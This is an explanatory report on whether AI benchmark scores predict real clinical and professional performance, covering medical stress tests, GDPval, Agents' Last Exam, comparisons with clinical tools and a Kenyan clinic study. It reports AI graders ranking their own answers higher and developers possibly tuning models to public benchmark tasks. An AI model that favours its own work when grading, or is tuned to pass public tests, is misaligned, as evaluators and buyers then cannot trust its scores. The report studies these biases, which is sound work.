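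The shortcut becomes dangerous when the text and the image disagree. *The Image Was Normal. AI Saw a Heart Attack* (Sinha, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6, running each model five times per case. In one case, a 56-year-old man had discomfort in his upper abdomen after a spicy lunch. His heart tracing was normal and he needed only treatment for acid reflux. All six models reported signs of a heart attack that were not in the tracing, and none gave the correct answer in any run.

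In the other case, a boy on a wrestling team had a rash after a trip to a rural area. The intended diagnosis was a skin infection from a bug bite, but all 30 runs recommended the antibiotic for Lyme disease. When Sinha and colleagues removed the story and left only the photograph, 21 of 30 runs chose the right treatment. Here, at least, most of the models could interpret the image, but the story misled them. Relying on the story would raise their scores on an ordinary benchmark, where it usually points to the right answer.

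Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and Mercor, which published the test, sells datasets of such cases. The models tested were recent in June 2026, but the test predates GPT-5.6 Sol and later models.

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes an audit that stress-tested models by altering questions from MedQA and 192 cases from HealthBench, a set of open-ended health questions with doctors' marking criteria. For the HealthBench cases, an AI agent looked for a criterion that the model had met, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and rewrote the case to try to make the model violate it. It could add a distracting story, a misleading hint or a physiologically impossible detail. The audit found poor robustness in every model tested. Even before the changes, the best model, o3, scored only 42% on the HealthBench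 cases.

Because the agent was trying to cause failures, its success rate does not predict how often a model would fail with ordinary patients. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, warns that they can be clinically unrealistic, partly because their data do not always resemble routine records. A stress test is most informative when its changes are ones that occur in real clinics, such as a missing scan or an irrelevant remark from a patient.

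## What the tests leave out of professional work

A benchmark with no leaked questions or faulty tasks can still test the wrong work. The MedQA question about the man with pain on urinating includes the detail that he had unprotected sex on a recent trip. A doctor in a clinic has to ask about that, and the patient may not want to say. The exam question ends at the diagnosis, but the doctor may also have to start treatment before the lab results arrive, persuade the man to tell his partner, and see him again if the pain doesn't go away.

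Suppose a test covers 40% of a job and a model gets 95% of that part right. Its success rate across the whole job could be anywhere from 38% to 98%, depending on how it does on the other 60%. With a perfect test score, the range would still be 40% to 100%.

How models compare with doctors can depend on the type of question, even within one exam. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compared the two on an exam in prenatal diagnosis. The models did at least as well as the doctors on factual recall, and ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right. On questions that described a patient, even the best model scored up to 25 points below the chief physician. The comparison included only two doctors, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

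### Clinical notes in place of exam questions

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, built from 59 existing datasets. The tasks use text from actual care, such as hospital notes and online consultations, which is full of abbreviations and non-standard phrases. DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 92 on a set of US licensing questions, scored 44.2 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score, 44.8.

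Two accounts soon confused these numbers. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the benchmark, presented the 92 and the 44.8 as scores of the same model in *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) then concluded that the best model handled fewer than half of the clinical tasks. But 44.8 is an average of several different measures, not a share of tasks. The table shows the measures used for six of the eight types of task.

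| Type of task | Measure | Best score without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one statement follows from another | Accuracy | 87.6 |
| Sorting texts into categories | Accuracy | 70.9 |
| Finding and labelling medical terms | F1 | 49.4 |
| Summarising notes | Word overlap | 34.7 |
| Answering questions in free text | Word overlap | 18.4 |
| Assigning standard medical codes | Accuracy or F1 | 9.9 |

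F1 combines the share of the model's entries that are correct with the share of the correct entries that it found. Word overlap counts the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, so a good answer can score very low if it is worded differently. Suppose the reference summary is "admitted with high blood pressure, discharged on amlodipine" and the model writes "came in with hypertension, sent home taking amlodipine". The meaning is the same, but the summaries share only two of eight words and no pair of neighbouring words, so the model would score about 17 out of 100.

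Some of the shortfall also came from instructions that didn't fully convey what the task's makers wanted. When Wu and colleagues added five randomly chosen solved examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest of any model. No clinicians did the tasks, so nobody knows what a good doctor would score.

The sorting tasks are probably the fairest comparison with an exam, because the model also picks from fixed options. The best model averaged 70.9% on them, about 21 points below 92%, though the two figures belong to different models. Assigning the standard codes that hospitals use for billing and records is a clearer weakness. Licensing exams barely cover these codes, and the models scored only around 15 even when given examples. On one task available in both English and a full Russian translation, every model did better in English. All these models are now old, and current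 ones may do much better.

### One case in several stages

Doctors usually begin with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and then use tests to narrow it down. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on this process using 29 published teaching cases. The models first received the patient's history and symptoms, and later the examination findings and lab results. At each stage they answered select-all-that-apply questions, and they received the next information even if their previous answers were wrong.

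According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The two figures seem to use different scoring rules. The 80% figure comes from a strict rule, under which an answer fails unless it includes every correct option and no incorrect one. The medical newsletter Peter Attia MD reports that the models scored about 75% on differentials with partial credit, and that under the strict rule they failed on the final diagnosis less than 40% of the time, a much weaker result than 90% success.

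A scoring rule that fails a model unless it judges every option correctly can turn a moderate difference between models into a large one. If a question has six options and a model judges each correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right only 0.75⁶ = 18% of the time, so it fails 82% of such questions. A model that is right 95% of the time on each option fails only 26%, so a 20-point gap in accuracy per option becomes a 56-point gap in failure rates.

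Even in a regression that did not rely on the strict rule, Rao and colleagues found that accuracy was about 21 points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses. One of the researchers told Medical Economics that even if the final answer is right, a poor differential can lead to unnecessary tests or delay a stroke patient's care by an hour. But the strict rule doesn't separate harmful mistakes from harmless ones, since it counts leaving out a stroke the same as adding one unlikely condition.

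Rao and colleagues also turned off the models' optional reasoning settings and did not give the questions to doctors. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) did include doctors, and its results were more favorable to the model. It compared OpenAI's o1-preview with physicians on real emergency cases in Boston, at triage, at the first examination and at admission. The medical reference service epocrates gives the figures from the version later published in Science. Reviewers who did not know who had written each diagnosis judged the model right or nearly right at triage in 67.1% of the 76 cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available.

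Doctors also find the early stage of a case hard, so the staged cases don't show that models are worse than doctors at that stage. Neither study tested whether a model can gather the information itself, since in both the model worked from facts that someone else had collected and written down.

### Whole jobs across occupations

Office work is easier to turn into a test than the work of an emergency department, and OpenAI has tried to do so for much of the US economy. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request and usually some reference files. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

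An expert in the same occupation compares the AI's work with a human professional's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour. The score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rates the AI's work at least as good as the human's. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in 2025, at 47.6%. Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, as one would expect for work with no single right answer.

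GDPval leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, on unwritten knowledge or on a company's own software. It also gives the model everything it needs in one request. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, so that it had to work out for itself where to find data and what format to use. The score doesn't show how bad the failures are. When experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its work in them as catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer.

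Somebody also has to check the work. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than the experts, but reviewing its work took an expert 109 minutes on average, compared with 404 minutes to do the task from scratch. If the expert reviews the model's attempt and redoes the task when it isn't good enough, the expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the time the expert needs alone and *w* the share of attempts that are good enough. With GPT-5's 39%, this comes to about 360 minutes, so the expert works only 1.12 times faster than before. With GPT-4o, at 12.5%, the expert would be slower than without AI.

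Scores have since risen a lot. On Mercor's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 scores 85.6% on GDPval's public tasks and Grok 4.6 scores 86.0%. On Mercor's extension, whose tasks are not public, they score 62.9% and 61.8%. Of the five leading models listed, Claude Fable 5 has the lowest score on the public tasks (78.6%) but the highest on the extension (65.3%). The extension's tasks may be harder, or developers may have tuned some models to the public ones.

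For the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, a Berkeley-led team (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 250 professionals for projects they had already finished, many of which had taken days or weeks. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. An AI agent gets a computer with the right software and up to five hours. In most cases, a program then checks the agent's files against an expert's hidden version, and the agent passes only with full marks.

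PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported in July that the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, completed 26.2% of the tasks in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. A later version of the benchmark's paper gives 24.0%. Gemini 4 Carbon now leads with 45.9% on *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark. The leaderboard uses a revised set of 122 public tasks, so the rise since July is only a rough measure of progress.

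An agent that fails a task may have done most of it. Gemini 4 Carbon averages 77.4% when partial credit counts. The value of partly finished work depends on the job. A client might fix a nearly finished spreadsheet in minutes, but a machine part with one wrong dimension is scrap. Sun and colleagues put tasks in the hardest tier partly because agents failed them, so the near-zero results on that tier, which got a lot of attention, mean less than they seem to.

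Of the 55 fields, SWE-bench covered five, GDPval 16 and the exam-style MMLU 26, according to a classification made with help from an AI model. Sixteen major benchmarks together missed 13 fields. Even when a benchmark covers a field, it can test very little of the work done there. The revised set has 19 health tasks, including a survival analysis on public cancer data, and only two legal tasks, one of which is to calculate fees from a billing register. A hospital or law firm would learn little from these tasks about how an agent would deal with patients or clients.

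### People on the same tasks

A score of 45.9% is not necessarily less than half of what a professional would get. Sun and colleagues report no scores for people working under the same time limit and marking rule, and people can do surprisingly badly on such tests.

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes an experiment in which Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience. They worked through four month-end scenarios, searching a company's files for the right numbers and producing a table of results. They scored about 37% on average. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

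This is strong evidence that current models beat junior accountants at well-defined work of this kind, but weaker evidence about accounting as a whole. The tasks were simplified versions of ones that Mercor had designed to make AI models fail, with hidden traps that built on each other, so missing a single number could ruin a score. Mercor's own task writers expected a junior accountant to get about 30%. The participants had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company, and nobody tested how they dealt with clients. They also have licences and jobs, and presumably don't get 63% of their real work wrong, so their scores don't predict how much of that work they get right.

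Mercor has a commercial interest here too. It sells datasets and practice environments to AI developers, according to its *Frontier data for frontier AI*, and it gains from demand for harder tests. Barton is nevertheless open about the study's limits, including that it was meant to measure uplift, the difference that access to AI makes to people's work, but couldn't because the models' scores were already perfect.

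### Does more realism close the gap?

Newer benchmarks test some of what earlier ones leave out. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that tasks in GDPval and SWE-bench end as soon as the goal is met, so they can't show whether an agent recovers from later failures or uses what it has learned. Its own test has agents run a business over a long period. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) links assignments so that experience from one can help with the next. It also describes another benchmark, ClawMark, in which work lasts several days and the online services the agent uses change during that time. A model that does well on these benchmarks has shown more of the abilities professional work requires than a model that passes an exam.

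But automatic marking needs something to check the work against, which limits how realistic a task can be. Sun and colleagues would reject "design an RPG game with monsters", for example, because there is no correct version to compare the result with. They would accept a task to reproduce an existing game, but that leaves out the design work, which is presumably most of a game designer's job. GDPval avoids this problem by using human judges, but each comparison takes over an hour, which makes it expensive, and the tasks still don't include a client who changes their mind.

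Benchmark makers also look for tasks that models fail. Barton describes how this pushes tests away from ordinary work and towards tasks that no single person could finish in a reasonable time. A harder benchmark then separates the leading models better, but it isn't necessarily more like professional work.

Top scores on tests of professional work now range from 15.8% on MBABench 2.0, which tests financial modeling in spreadsheets, to 84.2% on Mercor's APEX-Agents, which covers three jobs in professional services. Both tests are meant to be realistic, and their leading models are of the same generation. Given this gap, scores depend heavily on which tasks the makers chose and how strictly they mark them. So I don't expect realism alone to make a test's scores match success rates at work, though the test may still rank models correctly.

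## Whether higher-scoring models do better on realistic tasks

To check whether a benchmark ranks models correctly, researchers need results for the same models on the benchmark and on something closer to real use. Benchmark makers rarely collect both. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. They recorded whether the makers had compared benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting, for example MedQA scores with how well a model supports doctors in practice. According to the review's coding sheet, the makers of only 23 benchmarks, about 5%, had done so.

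The paper's main text gives a much higher figure of 31.2%, apparently because it also counts 119 benchmarks that the reviewers considered realistic in themselves. That seems generous, since fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. On the other hand, the review leaves out medical journals and benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it could not count later comparisons by other researchers. Bean and colleagues also found that only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the rest, a reader can't easily tell whether the benchmark's own ranking of models is due to chance.

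### A collection of failures

Few direct comparisons exist, so some critics argue from examples instead. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which they say a system did well on some measure but fell short in use. They conclude that the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is systematic rather than anecdotal.

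Their collection can't support that conclusion. They don't explain how they chose the cases, and every case they list is a failure. The same 28 failures could have come from 40 deployments, in which case high scores would be a poor guide to success, or from 4,000, in which case high scores might be a very good guide. Nearly every case also involves only one system or type of tool, so it doesn't show whether a lower-scoring alternative would have done better.

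Some cases in Mondal and Bhardwaj's paper have little to do with its subject, generative AI. They include a score for predicting whether offenders will reoffend and false alarms from heart monitors. Another case relies on memory experiments from 2006 and 2011 that involved no AI. Mondal and Bhardwaj infer from them that AI summaries plausibly harm learning.

The collection is more useful for showing how a score can mislead. A score may measure a convenient stand-in for what matters. One algorithm predicted patients' healthcare costs as a proxy for their need for care, and Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. A test may also measure how well people work with AI help but fail to detect that they are losing the skill to work without it. A good average may hide poor results for a group of people. Any of these problems could reverse a ranking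 if it affected one system more than another, but finding out how often that happens requires data on many models.

### MedQA and other medical tests

In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) gathered such data for medicine. They found 168 studies, published between January 2023 and January 2025, that had tested at least three language models on the same medical task. The studies contained 702 results for 85 models on 195 tasks. For each task, Kim and Yoon correlated the models' ranking with their ranking on MedQA and other benchmarks. They then averaged the correlations, giving somewhat more weight to larger studies.

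MedQA had the highest average rank correlation of the 15 benchmarks, at 0.59. Another measure of rank agreement, Kendall's tau, is easier to interpret. Take every pair of models and let *c* be the share of pairs in which the model with the higher MedQA score also did better on the medical task. If there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, or *c* − (1 − *c*), so

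*c* = (1 + *τ*) / 2.

MedQA's average tau was 0.52, which means that the model with the higher MedQA score did better on realistic tasks about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result varied a lot with the type of task.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Rank correlation | Kendall's tau | Higher scorer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing treatment | 5 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 87% |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 82% |
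| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 81% |
| Answering patients' questions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Overall management of a patient | 14 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 73% |
| Extracting information from clinical text | 13 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 60% |

MedQA scores therefore seem to be a fair guide to which model knows more medicine, but a weak guide to which model will find the right facts in a patient's notes. Several rows contain few tasks, so the exact order of the rows is uncertain.

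The study's main limit is its measure of clinical performance. Of the results Kim and Yoon call "real-world", 66% were scores on multiple-choice questions and the rest were ratings by people. None recorded what happened to a patient. The study mostly shows that scores on one medical test predict scores on another. MedQA scores also predicted results better on tests more like MedQA, with a correlation of 0.76 for tasks taken from board exams and 0.54 for tasks based on written descriptions of patients.

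The correlation was 0.60 for multiple-choice tasks and 0.55 for tasks that people rated, so it did not depend entirely on the multiple-choice format. This is some evidence that MedQA also ranks models reasonably well when they have to write an answer, though people rated only 25 tasks.

Each task compared only 3.6 models on average. With three models, a random shuffle produces the correct order one time in six, so the result for a single task is weak evidence. An average of 0.52 over dozens of tasks is unlikely to be luck. But the same models appeared repeatedly, and more than half of the results came from OpenAI's GPT family. Many of the pairs were probably GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5, which are easy to rank. Kim and Yoon also estimated 42% of the medical benchmark scores because nobody had published them. When they tested their method by hiding known scores, its average error was about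 two points. That is small compared with the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but large enough to reverse the order of two leading models.

MedQA's advantage over tests with no medical content was surprisingly small. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had a tau of 0.464, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, had a tau of 0.465. Someone choosing between two models by GSM8K score would have picked the better one for a medical task 73% of the time, compared with 76% using MedQA.

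### When all the scores rise together

If scores on a school maths test predict performance on realistic medical tasks nearly as well as medical exam scores do, most of that predictive power can't come from medical knowledge. More likely, some models are better than others at almost everything, partly because newer models tend to improve on older ones in every area.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) measures how far recent models with higher benchmark scores also do better on realistic tasks, using a leaderboard from the company Artificial Analysis. The data cover 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is a model with one setting for how much it reasons. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, are meant to resemble paid professional work or tasks with several steps. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

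Zhu used factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among benchmark scores. Zhu extracted three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. The models' release dates alone explained about half of the variation in that factor.

A shared upward trend like this can make a benchmark look better at prediction than it is. Suppose that benchmark scores and usefulness at work both rise over time but are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation across models would then be the product of each one's correlation with release date. If date explains half of the variation in each, both correlate with date at √0.5, or about 0.71, and with each other at 0.5. Yet among models released in the same month, the one with the higher score would be no more likely to be the more useful. To remove the trend, researchers can calculate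 a partial correlation:

*r*′ = (*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)),

where *r* is the correlation between score and outcome, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with release date.

Kim and Yoon did not adjust their correlation of 0.59 for release date. The adjusted correlation would be only 0.18 if release date explained half of the variation in both MedQA scores and medical results, and 0.45 if it explained a quarter of each. Nobody has measured these shares for the studies Kim and Yoon collected, so the two figures only illustrate how much the adjusted correlation could depend on these shares.

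Later models are better on the whole, so a hospital deciding whether to replace a two-year-old model can reasonably take a much higher score as a good sign. But a correlation across several years of releases can greatly exaggerate how well scores rank models of the same age, so it may mislead a hospital choosing between two models released around the same time.

Zhu also removed the effect of release date from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so it is unclear how much of the general factor was due to release date. But the benchmarks still shared much of their variation after the adjustment, which suggests that some models are generally more capable than others of the same age.

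Zhu then hid each work-like benchmark in turn and forecast its scores from the other 11. All the forecasts were for models that had not been used to fit the method. The table gives the share of variation in the hidden scores that each kind of forecast explained.

| Information used for the forecast | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale, with no test scores | 46% |
| Average score on the other benchmarks | 77% |
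| Three factors drawn from the other benchmarks | 81% |

The first row shows how well a forecaster can predict results without testing the models. Adding scores from other benchmarks improves the predictions a lot, and a simple average of those scores provides most of the improvement. Using three factors instead of the average gave a small further gain that was unlikely to be due to chance. This gain appeared with linear prediction models, but three factors did worse than the average with prediction models built from decision trees.

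The 77% is probably a little too high as an estimate of how well academic tests predict professional work, because the other 11 benchmarks included the remaining three work-like ones. Zhu did not run the stricter test of hiding all four at once. Zhu also predicted only scores on other benchmarks from the same leaderboard, so the result doesn't show whether any of these scores predicts how a model does at an actual job.

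### Two studies of tools for doctors

Many doctors now ask AI clinical questions. They can use a general model or a specialised tool such as OpenEvidence, which draws on medical literature. According to the company, an estimated 40% of US physicians use OpenEvidence. Two studies compared it with general models and reached opposite conclusions.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenEvidence and a similar tool, UpToDate Expert AI, with leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The test used 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of open-ended health questions. In the paper's first version, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 alone graded the HealthBench answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came top.

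In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer for *Nature Medicine* objected that OpenAI had made the benchmark, the grader and the winning model, and called this an "unavoidable epistemic circularity". Even if GPT-5 had never been exposed to the questions, it might be biased towards the same style of answer as the grader. Another reviewer added that such comparisons partly measure how new a model is, which favours general models because their developers update them more often.

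Vishwanath and colleagues responded by replacing the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These were also the three general models under test in the revised study, so each model still helped grade its own answers. More usefully, they added 100 questions that clinicians at the NYU Langone hospital system had asked its own GPT service during routine care. Twelve clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which AI system had written them.

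The general models again scored higher than the clinical tools. Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. Individual scores were noisy, and clinicians agreed on single answers only slightly more than expected by chance, but all 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools. OpenEvidence scored lowest for clarity, and UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions.

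HealthBench scores predicted this ranking well. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, the published scores were 88.0% for GPT, 79.3% for Gemini, 77.0% for Claude, 62.6% for OpenEvidence and 61.3% for UpToDate. The clinicians ranked the systems in the same order, except that they put Gemini ahead of GPT, so the rank correlation is 0.9. A random ordering of five systems would match the clinicians' ranking at least this closely about one time in 24. But GPT's lead of almost nine points over Gemini on HealthBench disappeared when clinicians judged the answers to real questions. This is consistent with the reviewer's suspicion that the benchmark favoured its maker's model, though the difference between the two sets of questions could also explain it.

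Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the reverse. Their question set, Real-POCQi, contains 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in June 2026. Other doctors saw two anonymous answers side by side and chose the better one on five criteria. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on the other four criteria.

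| | NYU questions | OpenEvidence questions |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked them | Clinicians using the hospital's GPT service | Doctors using OpenEvidence |
| Number of questions | 100 | 620 |
| Who judged the answers | 12 clinicians | 149 doctors, matched to the question's specialty |
| How they judged | Scored each answer from 1 to 4 | Chose between two answers |
| How researchers reached OpenEvidence | Through its website | Through a direct software connection |
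| Best-rated system | Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the questions came from users of the kind of product that won. Doctors may learn which questions a tool handles well and take the others elsewhere, so each set could favour its own source. Feng and colleagues raise this possibility, but it can't fully explain the conflicting results, because the doctors in their study also preferred OpenEvidence on 187 HealthBench questions, by 14.1 points on accuracy. Vishwanath and colleagues had found OpenEvidence far behind on questions from the same benchmark. Some of the difference must therefore come from how the answers were judged, how the researchers accessed the tool, or updates to OpenEvidence between the studies.

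One reason for caution about the second result is that OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, although the researchers are not affiliated with the company and analysed the results with the systems' names hidden. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.8% responded. About half of the participants had OpenEvidence accounts and might have recognised or preferred its style. Doctors without accounts also favoured OpenEvidence, but by a smaller margin.

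Answer length also influenced the judges. Every system came out ahead on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, which may partly explain its last place. Length can't account for OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, because their answers were about as long as OpenEvidence's.

The studies don't show that either kind of tool is generally better. A hospital would learn more by having its own doctors compare answers to their own questions, using the product they would use at work. That would rank the answers, but it wouldn't show whether the tools improve patients' health. Spichak, who covered the dispute for the medical publisher JMIR, reports that there is little independent evidence on that question for either kind of tool.

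### AI graders that favour their own answers

Expert judges are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use AI models as graders. OpenAI's models are the most common graders in medical benchmarking, according to a review cited in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). If graders favour certain models, a benchmark can rank models wrongly even when its questions are realistic.

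Feng and colleagues tested this by giving three of the models the same pairs of answers that the doctors had judged. The four systems form six pairs, which makes 30 comparisons of rank across the five criteria. The reported correlations imply that Gemini's rankings matched the doctors' on 22 of the 30, Claude's on 19 and GPT-5.5's on 12, fewer than the 15 expected by chance. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy. The AI graders usually agreed with the doctors about which system was best, so most of the disagreement was about the order of the others.

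Ansari and colleagues measured self-preference more precisely. Eight models each answered the 620 Real-POCQi questions, then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written each one. Because a model's own answer might really be the best, the researchers compared the rank the model gave it with the average rank the other seven gave it. Models placed their own answers 1.22 places higher on average (1.18 to 1.26) than the other models did, and all eight showed the bias.

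Removing the marking criteria did not eliminate the bias, and revealing who had written each answer reduced it only slightly. The bias was about half as large when the models judged simulated conversations with patients. Because the models were compared with other AI graders, these figures measure how far models favour themselves relative to each other, not how far they depart from a doctor's judgement. They also concern a model grading itself, whereas the reviewer complained about GPT-4.1 grading a newer model from the same company.

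A shift of 1.22 places would rarely move the worst of eight answers to first place, but it could easily reverse the order of two models of similar quality, which is what buyers are usually comparing when they choose between leading products. Ansari and colleagues recommend using graders from several developers. That should reduce the effect of each grader's bias towards itself, but it doesn't guarantee agreement with experts. When Feng and colleagues combined their graders from three different companies, the panel matched the doctors on only 14 of the 30 comparisons.

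## Language models in clinics

A hospital that picks the better of two models still doesn't know whether that model will help its patients. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that getting models into clinical use is now a bigger obstacle than building better ones. They studied AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. AI Consult is one of the few language model tools that researchers have followed from the advice it gives to what happens to the patients.

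### How the alerts work

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has completed a three-year course and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. The officer types notes into an electronic record. Each time the officer finishes the section for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o without the patient's name. It also sends instructions that include Kenyan guidelines and examples of minor and serious problems.

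The model's reply comes in one of three colours. Green means it found no problem. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means a serious concern and appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the plan or keep it.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a yellow alert for a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold. The alert flagged his raised heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

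Penda adjusted the alerts repeatedly. An early version gave red alerts for so many gaps in the patient's history that officers could not have acted on them all, so Penda relaxed that threshold but kept the red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature. Penda also chose GPT-4o partly for its speed. A slower reasoning model might score higher on hard medical questions but be less useful in the clinic, because its advice could arrive after the officer had explained the treatment to the patient.

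### Errors in the records of 40,000 visits

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without it across nearly 40,000 visits. For a random sample of 5,666 visits, 108 doctors rated the records from 1 to 5 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover visits from 1 March, after Penda had improved the tool's speed and reliability and begun coaching clinicians to use it.

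| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult (95% interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

These are relative reductions. One fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits is a fall of 5.5 percentage points, so the error rate must have dropped from about 35% to 29%. By the same calculation, treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a comment on the study, warns that the high initial error rates and an unusual way of measuring errors may have inflated the benefit.

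Two doctors rated the same record for 1,387 of the visits, and they often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement adds noise, but it would not create a difference between the groups because the doctors did not know which group each visit belonged to.

The larger problem is that the doctors saw only the records. AI Consult encourages officers to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A visit could therefore look better because the officer wrote down a question that officers without the tool also asked but did not record. The biggest improvement was in history and examination, where this is most likely.

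OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the records and took part in the analysis. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked at Penda. The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the records. Its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that the model's figure may be larger because one language model was rating notes written with advice from another.

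When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference well within chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. The share who sought care elsewhere did not differ between the groups either, but this may be a poor measure of quality. Patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those whose medicines were all appropriate (12.3%), perhaps because some had come wanting that medicine.

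### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a different team began a trial in 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). They enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed results for 9,347. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

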